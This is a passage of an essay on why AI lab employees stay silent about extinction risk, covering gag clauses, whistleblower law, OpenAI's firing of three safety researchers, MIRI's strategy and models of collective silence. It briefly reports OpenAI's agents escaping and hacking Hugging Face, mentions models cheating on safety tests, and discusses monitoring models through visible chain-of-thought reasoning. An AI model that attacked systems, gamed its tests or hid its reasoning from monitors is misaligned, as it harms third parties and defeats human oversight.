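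Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that promising not to enforce a term is different from deleting it from a signed contract. Google could have left the old contracts unchanged out of habit or to save its lawyers work. But if it does not intend to enforce the clause and no longer wants it for new staff, it would lose very little by removing it from the old contracts too.

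British law already limits what such a clause can do. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it bars the worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a failure of a specified kind, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety.

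Section 43J therefore removes only part of the clause. An engineer who tells a regulator that her lab hid a failed safety test is probably protected. She may not be protected if she tells a newspaper that her former bosses are greedy and careless, because that is an opinion. The Act also sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling the employer. It covers a future danger only if harm is "likely", so a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could not be confident of winning.

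One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the lifetime ban but expected it to silence colleagues anyway, saying that if it was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The employee can't know Google's purpose, but the effect is plausible, and a little arithmetic helps to explain it. Suppose a worker is 95% sure that a court would side with her. If losing would cost her £500,000, the clause still carries an expected cost of:

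0.05 × £500,000 = £25,000

She would also have to pay a lawyer, perhaps for years, and might not recover all the money even if she won. The only sure way to find out whether the clause binds her is to break it and see what Google does. A cautious person would say nothing, so Google would never have to defend the clause in court.

The clause cannot explain all of the silence at DeepMind. Some staff evidently did not know or had forgotten that they had signed it, so it can't have kept them quiet before October. Liguori and Kirsch knew about it and spoke anyway, and no legal action by Google against either of them appears to be public. Liguori also mentioned fear of retaliation and career damage, which would remain if Google removed the clause.

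Both resigned over military contracts, so their departures show little about how many people at DeepMind fear extinction. But the clause would also restrain someone who feared extinction, if saying so meant criticising Google.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to people. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading those steps is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving. A model that did more of its thinking internally might be more capable but would be harder to monitor.

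The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

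Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak said he had complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. They had the three unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear.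 A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation also found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published". It gave no details, saying it generally kept employment matters private. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it remained very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

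The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property.

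Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

OpenAI's version has some support. A news site had published a story about one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, and two of the researchers had been in touch with the man the company suspected. Korbak does not deny using Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. The spokeswoman said this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they can also erase evidence that might have cleared him. OpenAI's leaders publicly agree with the three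 researchers that the industry should preserve its ability to monitor models, so it is not obvious that the company wanted to punish them for that opinion.

The researchers' account also has support. OpenAI has published no evidence that any of them leaked information. It fired three critics at the same time, while they were pressing it on a design choice that could affect its competitive position. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

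All three worked on safety, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because OpenAI had asked or allowed some of its safety researchers to deal with outside experts. A search for leaks to such experts would lead to safety researchers even if nobody at the company minded their views. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a breach of its rules, dissent, or both.

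Staff who remain at OpenAI have the same problem, so the dismissals are a deterrent even if the company acted fairly. An employee who knew her colleagues were fired for leaking a model's design could keep quiet about designs and continue to criticise. If she knows only that they talked to auditors, used Signal and complained, she may stop doing all three. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, but their fear would be reasonable.

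The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the firings as a pretext for breaking it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said staff had previously been able to disagree openly but were now unsure of their position. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and later described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company.

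Wang also wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. When OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, it also fired Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had worked on superintelligence. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These cases may be unrelated, but an employee deciding whether to speak will notice that each involved a safety worker and a dispute that outsiders could not settle.

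### Secrets worth keeping

AI companies have some secrets they are right to protect. A lab may spend billions of dollars finding a better model design, and a rival that learned of it could copy it for very little. Some secrets would also be dangerous to release. If a researcher finds a way to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon, she should tell the people who can fix it and keep the method off the internet.

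Even companies that give outsiders access withhold some information. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, including to offices and internal tools, but it told employees not to share certain categories of information with them, such as model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from its pilot there.

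Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a different case for confidentiality when the Right to Warn letter appeared. He argued that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". If engineers expect to read their words in a newspaper, they may stop admitting mistakes to the safety team. His argument is strongest when managers act on what they hear in private, because otherwise confidentiality keeps the problem hidden.

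Spider's Web adds that criticising her employer does not make a worker impartial. She may misjudge the risk, lack some of the business context or simply dislike a decision the company was entitled to make.

An employee can often describe a danger without revealing confidential details. Balesni says he did this by removing sensitive details from his proposal. This is hardest when the design itself is the danger. To show that a new architecture hides a model's reasoning, a researcher may have to explain how the architecture works, and a company that wanted to suppress the concern could truthfully call that explanation a trade secret. Independent auditors and regulators bound to secrecy could hear the full explanation without passing it to competitors, which is one reason the Right to Warn signatories asked for such channels.

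### The decision as a sum

An employee who is considering whether to speak can be thought of as comparing one expected benefit with four costs:

net value to her = *p* × *V* − (*E* + *L* + *C* + *I*)

Here *p* is the chance that her speaking changes the outcome, and *V* is what that change would be worth to her. By speaking, she can expect to lose equity (*E*), pay legal expenses (*L*), forgo career earnings (*C*) and give up influence inside the company (*I*). Some people consider preserving that influence a good reason to stay and keep quiet.

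The following figures are invented for illustration. Each expected cost is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size.

| Cost | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 20% | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Legal | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Career | 25% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Influence | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $800,000 |

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that her warning leads to new rules, and that the rules would cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%. If she values her own survival at $10 million, a cut of one percentage point is worth $100,000 to her. Her expected benefit is:

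0.001 × $100,000 = $100

If she considers only herself, she would be paying $800,000 for something worth $100.

Everyone else would benefit from her warning too. If each of the world's eight billion people valued the same cut in risk at only $1,000, it would be worth $8 trillion, and a one in 1,000 chance of it would be worth $8 billion, which is 10,000 times the $800,000 that speaking would cost her. Split among all those people, her loss would come to a hundredth of a cent each, but they have no practical way to pay her.

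Economists call a benefit like this a public good, because people enjoy it whether or not they helped to provide it. The employee would gain the same safety if a colleague spoke instead, and she would keep her shares. If her colleagues reason the same way, too few speak, even though everyone would be better off if some did.

A little concern for other people can reverse the result. If speaking has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing about the change, she would need to value the change at $800 million to justify losing $800,000. She would reach that figure if she valued the added safety at ten cents for each of the world's eight billion people. This may be why people who speak out so often talk about a duty to the public. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign would have made little sense if he had valued only his own share of the benefit.

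The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. If the chance of making a difference were one in a million, she would need to value each stranger's extra safety at $100. An employee could therefore be very worried, care about other people and still stay silent because she thinks speaking would be useless. Her chance of making a difference may be lower if well-known colleagues have already given the same warning. Revealing a new fact about a particular model would probably make more difference than giving another estimate of the odds, but it would be more likely to break her confidentiality agreement.

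She may also be wrong about the danger. If her warning led to bad rules that delayed useful medicines, *V* would be negative, and everyone else would be better off if she had stayed silent. The conclusion that too few people speak therefore depends on the assumption that their warnings do more good than harm on average, which a sceptic like Yann LeCun would reject.

Speaking anonymously reduces most of the risks, but it also makes a warning less likely to have an effect, because readers have less reason to trust a source they can't identify. Whistleblower laws aim to reduce the risks without requiring anonymity.

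### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law, and much of what frightens AI researchers is legal. In the United States, federal law protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen the escape that led to the Hugging Face hack and told a government body about it.

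Financial law may help some employees indirectly. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so an employee who believed the company had misled them about its safety tests could probably report this as securities fraud. Financial whistleblowers can receive part of the resulting fines. But an employee who thinks Anthropic has described the danger accurately and should stop anyway has no fraud to report.

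California's Senate Bill 53 protects some disclosures about dangers that are not illegal. The danger must be catastrophic, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An early sign of trouble, such as a model that cheats on its safety tests, might not qualify. This protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and applies when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A researcher like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and announced his fears on X, would have trouble meeting either condition.

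**The European Union.** The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and set August 2026 as the start date. The directive protects workers who report to their employer or the authorities, and in some circumstances those who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. Workers cannot sign these rights away. The protection applies only if there is a breach of the law or reasonable grounds to believe there is one. The AI Act makes this condition easier to meet because it requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a lab that ignored such a risk could be breaking the law. Britain has left the EU, so DeepMind's London staff depend on the Employment Rights Act unless their work brings them under an EU country's law.

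Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies who report lawbreaking, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Federal law has protected government employees under that standard for decades. A worker who reasonably believed the danger existed would be protected even if she was wrong.

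A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not act, sue in federal court. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. Employers could not use a contract to make workers waive these rights. Back pay would compensate a dismissed researcher for lost salary, but her unvested shares could easily be worth more.

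The bill had not become law by November 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the Senate committee responsible for it. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Senators were still negotiating the defence bill in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

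The incoming Democratic majorities may improve the chances of AI legislation in general, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. Any bill that has not passed by January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Even if Congress passes the bill, it may do little for someone who wants to warn the public. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes the problem as agreements that discourage workers from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. An employee who told a senator about a specific danger would have a strong claim to protection, but if she told a newspaper that her company's whole project might end in extinction, she would probably still depend on her employer choosing not to retaliate.

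## Keeping quiet as a deliberate strategy

Some worried insiders would stay quiet even if speaking out did not hurt them personally, because they think public warnings make a catastrophe more likely. They argue that public critics lose influence, that warnings attract new competitors, that some details would help people do harm, that early warnings make later ones less credible, and that publicity makes AI risk a partisan issue. These arguments justify different amounts of silence. An employee who worries about dangerous details can still say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but one who worries about attracting competitors may prefer not to raise the subject at all.

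### Influence inside the lab

For a 2024 report to the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes what some lab employees told Gladstone privately. One worried that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not reliably contain an AGI, even though the lab believed one might arrive soon.

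Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of these employees had considered going public but thought they would probably lose their influence over key decisions if they did. This is second-hand evidence, and Harris did not say how many he meant. Gladstone was also urging the government to act, so it had a reason to stress how worried the employees were. The employees did tell Gladstone, a government contractor, about concerns they would not share with a newspaper under their own names.

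Their reasoning has three premises:

1. A worried employee can change some of the decisions that make AI more or less dangerous.
2. She would lose much of that influence if she criticised the company publicly.
3. Her public criticism would do less good than the influence she gave up.

If all three are true, she should keep quiet. In 2025 two critics of the labs challenged this conclusion in an online post. They asked lab employees who would rather ban the most dangerous AI than continue the current race to say so publicly, even if they did not quit. They also urged others who fear AI to be deeply sceptical of the motives of anyone who joined a lab and did not speak out.

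Several lab employees replied, and a safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the fullest defence of staying quiet. He did not expect a lab to fire someone over a single outspoken post, because that would risk creating a martyr. He worried more that senior managers would see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Employees also need permission to give interviews, and press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. He said he tells only the truth in interviews but avoids some topics, and he admitted that listeners who assume he is speaking freely may draw the wrong conclusions.

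People at other labs described different risks from speaking openly. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the current situation, and that saying such things inside Anthropic had not caused them much trouble. A former OpenAI employee remembered being afraid to speak publicly even when they hardly cared about keeping their job. Looking back, they could often find nothing specific that had been worth fearing.

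How much influence an employee risks by speaking publicly depends on where she works, and some employees probably overestimate the risk. Evan Hubinger publicly warned of extinction while still leading alignment research at Anthropic. Staff at OpenAI have more reason to be cautious, given the disputed dismissals of three safety researchers there.

It also depends on what she says. An employee who calls her own company reckless is attacking her colleagues, but one who says governments should stop every lab, including hers, is asking for a rule that would not put her employer at a disadvantage. The two critics thought this was more loyal than pressing the company to accept limits that its rivals could ignore. One of them, though, had a friend at a lab who feared that colleagues would react badly anyway.

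The participants disagreed most about how much speaking out would help. The DeepMind researcher doubted that a few more names would matter when Geoffrey Hinton was already warning everyone. He would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees had called for a shutdown. His main opponent thought a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Pacing the Frontier drew far more signatures the following year, but for a milder request, so it doesn't settle who was right.

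Much of this disagreement comes from different views of how hard it is to make AI safe. People who think a lab's safety team has a good chance of succeeding have much more reason to stay on it than people who think it will almost certainly fail. The DeepMind researcher did not think the problem was so hard that every current plan would fail, and he considered a ban politically unrealistic. He therefore refused to call for a ban partly because he disagreed with the idea, though outsiders could easily think he was hiding his views.

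### Warnings that attract competitors

Warning that AI could take over the world also implies that AI could become extremely powerful, and some listeners may decide to build it before someone worse does. If they would otherwise have started later or not at all, the warning has sped up the race to build it.

OpenAI is the usual example of how warnings about AI can backfire. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, which Yudkowsky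 thinks did enormous harm.

Altman may have been teasing a critic. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the post, treated it as a reply to Yudkowsky's attack on Altman two months earlier. But Altman's emails to Elon Musk in 2015 show that fear of AI, and of Google building it first, was one of their reasons for starting OpenAI.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the warnings. DeepMind already existed, and Google had the money and researchers to build advanced AI whether or not anyone feared it. Some people who worry about AI think the warnings helped overall, because companies with no interest in safety might otherwise have led the field. Warnings can also turn people who are building AI into critics of it. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, says Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to create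 smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after he looked into the danger, and the institute changed course around 2003.

The argument was much stronger in 2010, when few investors had heard of AGI, than it is in 2026. Investors now already know that AI might be powerful, so one more employee saying publicly that she is frightened is very unlikely to lead anyone to start a competing company.

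Governments are a better reason for concern, because a frightened government might join the race to build superintelligence. Vice President J.D. Vance still worried about losing to China soon after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which the race can end in human extinction. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

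### MIRI's years of secrecy

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research secret unless it had a specific reason to publish. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He argued that research meant to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will do so. He concluded that MIRI should delay publishing its ideas, possibly for a very long time.

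Soares illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, so that rounding errors cannot mislead anyone. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although nobody could have used it alone to make a computer recognise a cat. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, it should share them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, sharing them could bring dangerous AI closer.

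He also thought secrecy helped people think. Some MIRI researchers had been avoiding promising ideas because they were unsure the ideas would be safe to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything private.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the experiment would at least produce evidence about the consequences of such a policy. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but the research did not produce the breakthrough that was supposed to justify the secrecy.

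This argument supports secrecy about methods but not about beliefs. MIRI also stopped trying to persuade other AI researchers to take the danger seriously, but that was because Soares thought that most people who worried about AGI were already doing that kind of work, and that MIRI was better at research.

MIRI reversed its priorities in 2023. It had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Bourgon also found the public and politicians unexpectedly willing to listen. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking everyone for their p(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes public communication and policy change as the institute's top priority.

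In its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that many people who knew about the danger had "largely kept silent about it over the years" or discussed it only with other insiders. It asked them to start by talking to friends and family. A MIRI staff member disagreed with the new approach, and argued in a note to Bourgon's update that the institute would achieve more over the next few years by influencing decision makers at the labs and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for regulation.

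MIRI's experience is only a partial guide for insiders. MIRI does not train frontier models, so its staff had no position at a lab to lose by speaking out.

### Saving credibility

People have advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to protect its credibility rather than risk it on ideas that sound strange. This advice is based on the assumptions that listeners trust a person less after each apparent false alarm, and that the most important warning may have to come later. Someone who warns too early might then be ignored when the danger is obvious to her.

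How much credibility an early warning costs should depend on how confident it is. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher understands AI and a 50% chance that AI poses no danger at all. The researcher tells him there is a 10% chance of a disaster within ten years, and ten years pass safely. If the researcher was right, a safe decade had a 90% chance of happening. If AI was harmless, it was certain. The senator should now believe the researcher with probability:

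(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

His trust has barely fallen, from 50% to 47%. If the researcher had put the chance of disaster at 90%, the same calculation gives:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The senator would then have good reason to stop listening. Someone who includes an honest probability in a warning loses very little credibility, at least with a listener who remembers the number.

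If 2030 ends without a disaster, sceptics will probably quote Jacob Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade as though he had said it would. Jensen Huang already mocks the record of people who warn about AI. An employee who wants to be believed in 2032 has a reason to choose her words carefully, though this isn't a reason to say nothing.

The argument is more persuasive when applied to demands for action. In the 2025 debate, a lab researcher who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause said it now seemed premature. Politicians may agree to only one pause, and it would be more useful once researchers had better evidence of danger and AI systems that could help with safety research. But an employee can say that she expects a catastrophe without calling on governments to stop AI development this month.

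MIRI protects its credibility by checking its claims carefully. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a staff member writes that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not", and that the institute's high standards partly explain why it had published so little in the previous six months.

### Speaking plainly to politicians

Soares argued against caution in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He said that people who hint at their fears, or sound ashamed of them, teach listeners that those fears are shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest said something like AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little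 as three years.

Soares also wrote that he and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to comment on their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one said they had no time to read it. He acknowledged that most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. His essay also asked readers to order the book in advance, which may have given him a reason to sound encouraging.

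Soares and a friend disagreed about why Senate Bill 1047, the California safety bill, failed. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stricter rules. His friend, who helped write the bill, thought its defeat proved Soares wrong, because a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill's weakness had made it look suspicious, because if its drafters believed that everyone might die, it was odd that they asked for little more than annual safety reports. He admitted that the defeat was consistent with both views. The friend was later surprised by the praise for the book, but still wasn't sure that a blunter bill would have done better in California.

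ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has tested speaking plainly on a larger scale. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. People had told the group that no lawmaker would support a statement that mentioned extinction. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of those she met supported such a statement and also called for regulation of the most advanced systems.

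This is good evidence that plain speaking doesn't automatically end a conversation with a politician, but weaker evidence that plain speaking changes policy. The lawmakers had chosen to accept a meeting, signing committed them to very little, and García Martínez was assessing her own campaign. She counted signatures rather than compliments because she knew that politicians are usually polite to visitors.

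García Martínez's most useful finding for insiders is that whether lawmakers believe a warning depends on who gives it. If she told them herself that AI could cause extinction, she expected them to ask how, and she lacked the authority to convince them. Instead she showed them the one-sentence statement from 2023 and the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it. When some lawmakers objected that chief executives were exaggerating to attract investment, she mentioned current and former employees who had given similar warnings, some of whom had been willing to lose millions of dollars.

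So even quiet lobbying depends on someone having spoken publicly. The statement was still helping her two years after it was published, which is evidence against the idea that an early warning only uses up credibility. Insiders who speak publicly may also influence officials they never meet.

### Party politics

Some insiders fear partisanship because lasting laws usually need support from more than one party. If a warning becomes associated with one side, the other may reject it without considering the evidence. Private conversations avoid this, so an insider who wants strict laws might prefer them to a public campaign.

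The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is some evidence for this argument. Some Republicans had also objected to AI regulation before Donald Trump returned to office or soon afterwards, saying it would help China or protect the largest companies.

Yet Congress has not divided neatly by party. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 House roundtable where Republicans and Democrats all talked about their fears. Many of their fears had little to do with extinction. One Democrat asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and one Republican worried that an AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force.

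After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to ban superintelligence. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has given non-partisan briefings to more than 100 members of Congress and their staff.

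Silence would not necessarily keep the subject out of party politics. Politicians will argue about data centres, jobs and China whatever lab employees do, and if worried insiders stay quiet, lobbyists and campaigners will argue without them. Partisanship also can't explain every defeat, since a Democratic governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in a state that Democrats control.

### Checking whether quiet influence works

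An outsider can rarely tell whether a silent employee is making AI safer. Suppose a safety researcher persuades her managers to delay a model by two weeks. The company may never announce the delay, and if it does, it won't say who argued for it. Outsiders also won't hear about it if she tries and fails.

The successes of public pressure are better documented than those of private persuasion. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements after press coverage, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft federal bill after people criticised it online. Wiblin considers such results remarkable given the modest effort involved. He thinks public pressure works partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear losing staff who decide that they are working for the bad guys. But any list of visible successes will favour public pressure, because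 private persuasion happens out of public view.

Better evidence would show that a decision changed because of something an employee said privately. For example, an employee might object to a planned release in a dated memo, and later minutes might show that managers postponed it for the reasons she gave. A court case could make such documents public. Several cases would be much more convincing than one, especially if they included times when managers ignored what employees told them privately. It would also help to know whether employees who spoke publicly lost more influence than similar colleagues who did not speak publicly.

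Without records like these, the argument for quiet influence is very hard to disprove. If the lab behaves well, the employee can take some of the credit, and if it behaves badly, she can say it would have been worse without her. She can always put off objecting by saying she is saving her influence for a more important decision. Meanwhile, she may become fond of her colleagues, accept small compromises and gradually lose the willingness to object that made her presence valuable.

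The argument is also convenient, because an employee who accepts it keeps her salary, shares and friends at work. It could still be correct, but the risk of motivated reasoning is a good reason for her to check it more carefully than usual.

She could do so by writing down which decisions she expects to influence over the next year, and what her employer would have to do for her to speak publicly. She could leave out anything confidential and give a copy to a friend outside the company who doubts her plan. The friend can then tell her if the year passes without her changing any of those decisions, or if her employer meets her conditions for speaking publicly and she finds a reason to change them.

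## Why worried people wait for others to speak first

An employee who has decided she ought to warn the public may still wait for a colleague to do it first. A company can dismiss one critic much more easily than fifty, and the fiftieth person to say AI might kill everyone sounds much less strange than the first. If many employees reason this way, a lab full of worried people can stay quiet for years, and then dozens of them can speak out within a week.

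Something like this seemed to happen in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But a wave of warnings can also start because people have just seen something frightening, and they may not have been hiding any worries before that.

### Hiding a view and misreading other people's

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how a person taking a public position considers its possible effect on the outcome, its effect on her reputation, and the satisfaction of being honest. One person in a large group rarely changes the outcome, so she mostly weighs her reputation against that satisfaction.

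Kuran separates preference falsification from self-censorship. A researcher who wants her lab to stop training new models but tells her neighbours she can't wait for the next one is falsifying her preference. If she only changes the subject, she is censoring herself. Most of the silence at AI labs seems to be self-censorship, since few worried employees are known to have publicly claimed that AI is safe.

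An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is a belief about facts, not a preference. But Kuran argues that people who hide what they want usually have to hide some of what they know too, because their reasons would give them away. If the researcher described the safety test that frightened her, her neighbours could easily guess what she thought of the next model, so she keeps quiet and they never hear about the test.

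When people keep quiet about a view they share, each may wrongly think that few others hold it. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. In *Students' Attitudes* (1931), Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport found that many student fraternity members were privately willing to admit people from minority groups but believed that the other members were not.

Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland produced pluralistic ignorance in an experiment, which they described in *Pluralistic Ignorance* (1987). They gave students an article that was almost impossible to understand and told them they could ask for help. Nobody asked. Each student knew that embarrassment had kept her from asking, but she tended to assume that the others hadn't asked because they understood the article.

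Deborah Prentice and Miller found the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). Princeton students said they were less comfortable with the university's drinking habits than the average student. They could not all be right, because the average student's comfort is the average of their own answers.

At a lab where worried employees keep quiet, each would notice that nobody mentions extinction in meetings and conclude that the others are relaxed. Researchers could test for this misperception by asking employees how worried they are and how worried they think a typical colleague is. No published survey of lab staff appears to have asked both questions.

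### How one person can decide whether ten speak

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why two crowds with almost identical opinions can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted.

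A person's threshold depends on her circumstances as well as her beliefs. A terrified employee on a work visa might have a threshold of 50, while a mildly concerned employee who is already rich might have a threshold of 0.

Suppose Lab A has ten worried employees, each willing to speak once a certain number of colleagues have spoken. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1 to speak. The employee with a threshold of 2 speaks next, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

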